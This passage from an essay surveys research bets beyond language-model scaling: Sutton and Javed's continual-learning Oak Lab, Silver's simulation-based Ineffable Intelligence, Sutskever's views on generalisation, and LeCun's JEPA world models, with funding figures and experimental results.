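Silver and Sutton's paper allows for starting with a pretrained model, but Sutton rejected even that in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a prior is an early belief that later events can confirm or correct. In his view, a language model predicts what a person would write next but has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can show that it was wrong, and what it has learned is not a prior.

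This is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero and VPT. Neither model was pretrained toward a goal, but pretraining made both succeed often enough for later training with rewards to work.

In 2026 Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In their interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton criticized language models less harshly than before. He called them an "amazing scientific breakthrough" but thought skill with language was only about a quarter of intelligence, and he did not object in principle to prior knowledge. He and Javed mainly complained that a language model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. Javed said a lab could do as much pretraining as it liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards.

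They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. No fixed model can be accurate everywhere, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one new example damages what it already knew. Some companies avoid this by pooling data. Javed's example was Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model updates on batches from many users, but he wants a model that can learn from one person. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes:

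1. Every parameter gets its own learning rate, which the system also learns. Most rates would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few parameters much.
2. The network keeps adding new units with random parameters, and ordinary training keeps the useful ones. Sutton and colleagues call this continual backpropagation.

Their published evidence mostly concerns a different problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn new things. In one experiment, an ordinary network learned to tell apart 2,000 pairs of picture types, one pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, about the level of a simple linear classifier. Adding fresh units largely prevented the decline. This does not show that a large model can keep its old knowledge while it learns, and Javed doubted that anyone could add the new algorithms to an existing model. If he is right,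 Oak Lab would have to train one from scratch, though it might still use human text.

Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks rules out the approach for labs with products to sell. If he is right, poor early results will not be evidence against Oak Lab, so outsiders may have to wait years for a fair test.

### Silver's Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Sutskever had made the fossil-fuel comparison in his "peak data" talk. Ineffable plans to train agents called "superlearners" in simulated environments to develop new abilities without human input. In September the company added six people it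 calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

Silver's plan and Sutton's theory conflict over simulation. Sutton said that any simulation people write is "microscopic" compared with the real world, and Javed argued that engineers would have to keep correcting it. Sutton and Javed want agents to build their own world models from experience instead. If Ineffable's staff write the simulators, they will reintroduce human knowledge, as OpenAI did with its shaped rewards for Dota.

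The usual reply to Silver is that nobody has publicly shown reinforcement learning from random parameters working on open-ended tasks. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five started that way, but each had a simulator that could produce millions of scored games. AlphaStar used human replays. A company training from random parameters would first have to find simulations rich enough to teach something like language or science, and nobody knows whether such simulations exist.

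The money behind the alternatives is large for new companies and small beside the main labs.

| Company | Founder | Main bet | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning in simulations, without human data | $1.1 billion, valuing it at $5.1 billion |
| Oak Lab | Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | Agents that never stop learning | Not given in their interview |
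| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and others | A new method, not described | About $3 billion by late 2025 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others | World models | About $1 billion |

Ineffable's $1.1 billion would pay for about three weeks of OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2026. Google and Nvidia both invested in Ineffable, and Google Cloud is supplying it with Nvidia chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Both earn far more from language models, so their backing looks more like a cheap hedge than a judgement that Silver is right.

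### Sutskever's "age of research" and LeCun's world models

In November 2025, in another interview with Patel, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when labs could count on improving results by scaling up a known recipe. He said it was now an age of research again, "just with big computers", and doubted that a hundred times more compute would transform the models.

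His main evidence was how badly models generalise. A coding model can do very well on a hard test, yet fix one bug by introducing a second, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared it to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is worse at ordinary work than a talented student who practised for 100. He suggested that reinforcement learning may contribute, because labs choose environments that resemble the tests they want to do well on. The examples are anecdotes, but they fit the weak transfer from maths to other subjects that Tan and colleagues measured.

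Sutskever said he had ideas about how to make models generalise better but would not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess them. Jerry Tworek helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found Core Automation. He considers learning during use one of the last missing pieces and thinks a company as commercial as OpenAI can no longer do that kind of research, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

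LeCun, whose cake analogy had made predictive learning the bulk of intelligence, left Meta to build AMI Labs, based in Paris. He still bets on prediction but objects to predicting every word or pixel, because many details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and useless. His design predicts a summary of what will happen:

$$L = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert$$

Here x is what a system sees now, a is an action and y is what it sees afterwards. The encoder E turns each view into a list of numbers, and the predictor P predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action. The encoder can ignore the leaves and keep the position of a cup. It could also make the loss zero without learning anything useful, by producing the same numbers for everything, so designers need extra measures, such as computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

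The best test of the idea came from LeCun's team at Meta in June 2025. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video without action labels. The team then trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings that included the actions. Given a picture of the goal, the robot used the predictor to estimate the results of many possible movements and chose those predicted to end closest to the goal, without a reward or reinforcement learning. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings 65–80% of the time. These were short movements towards goals that a photograph can show, unlike a working program or a correct proof.
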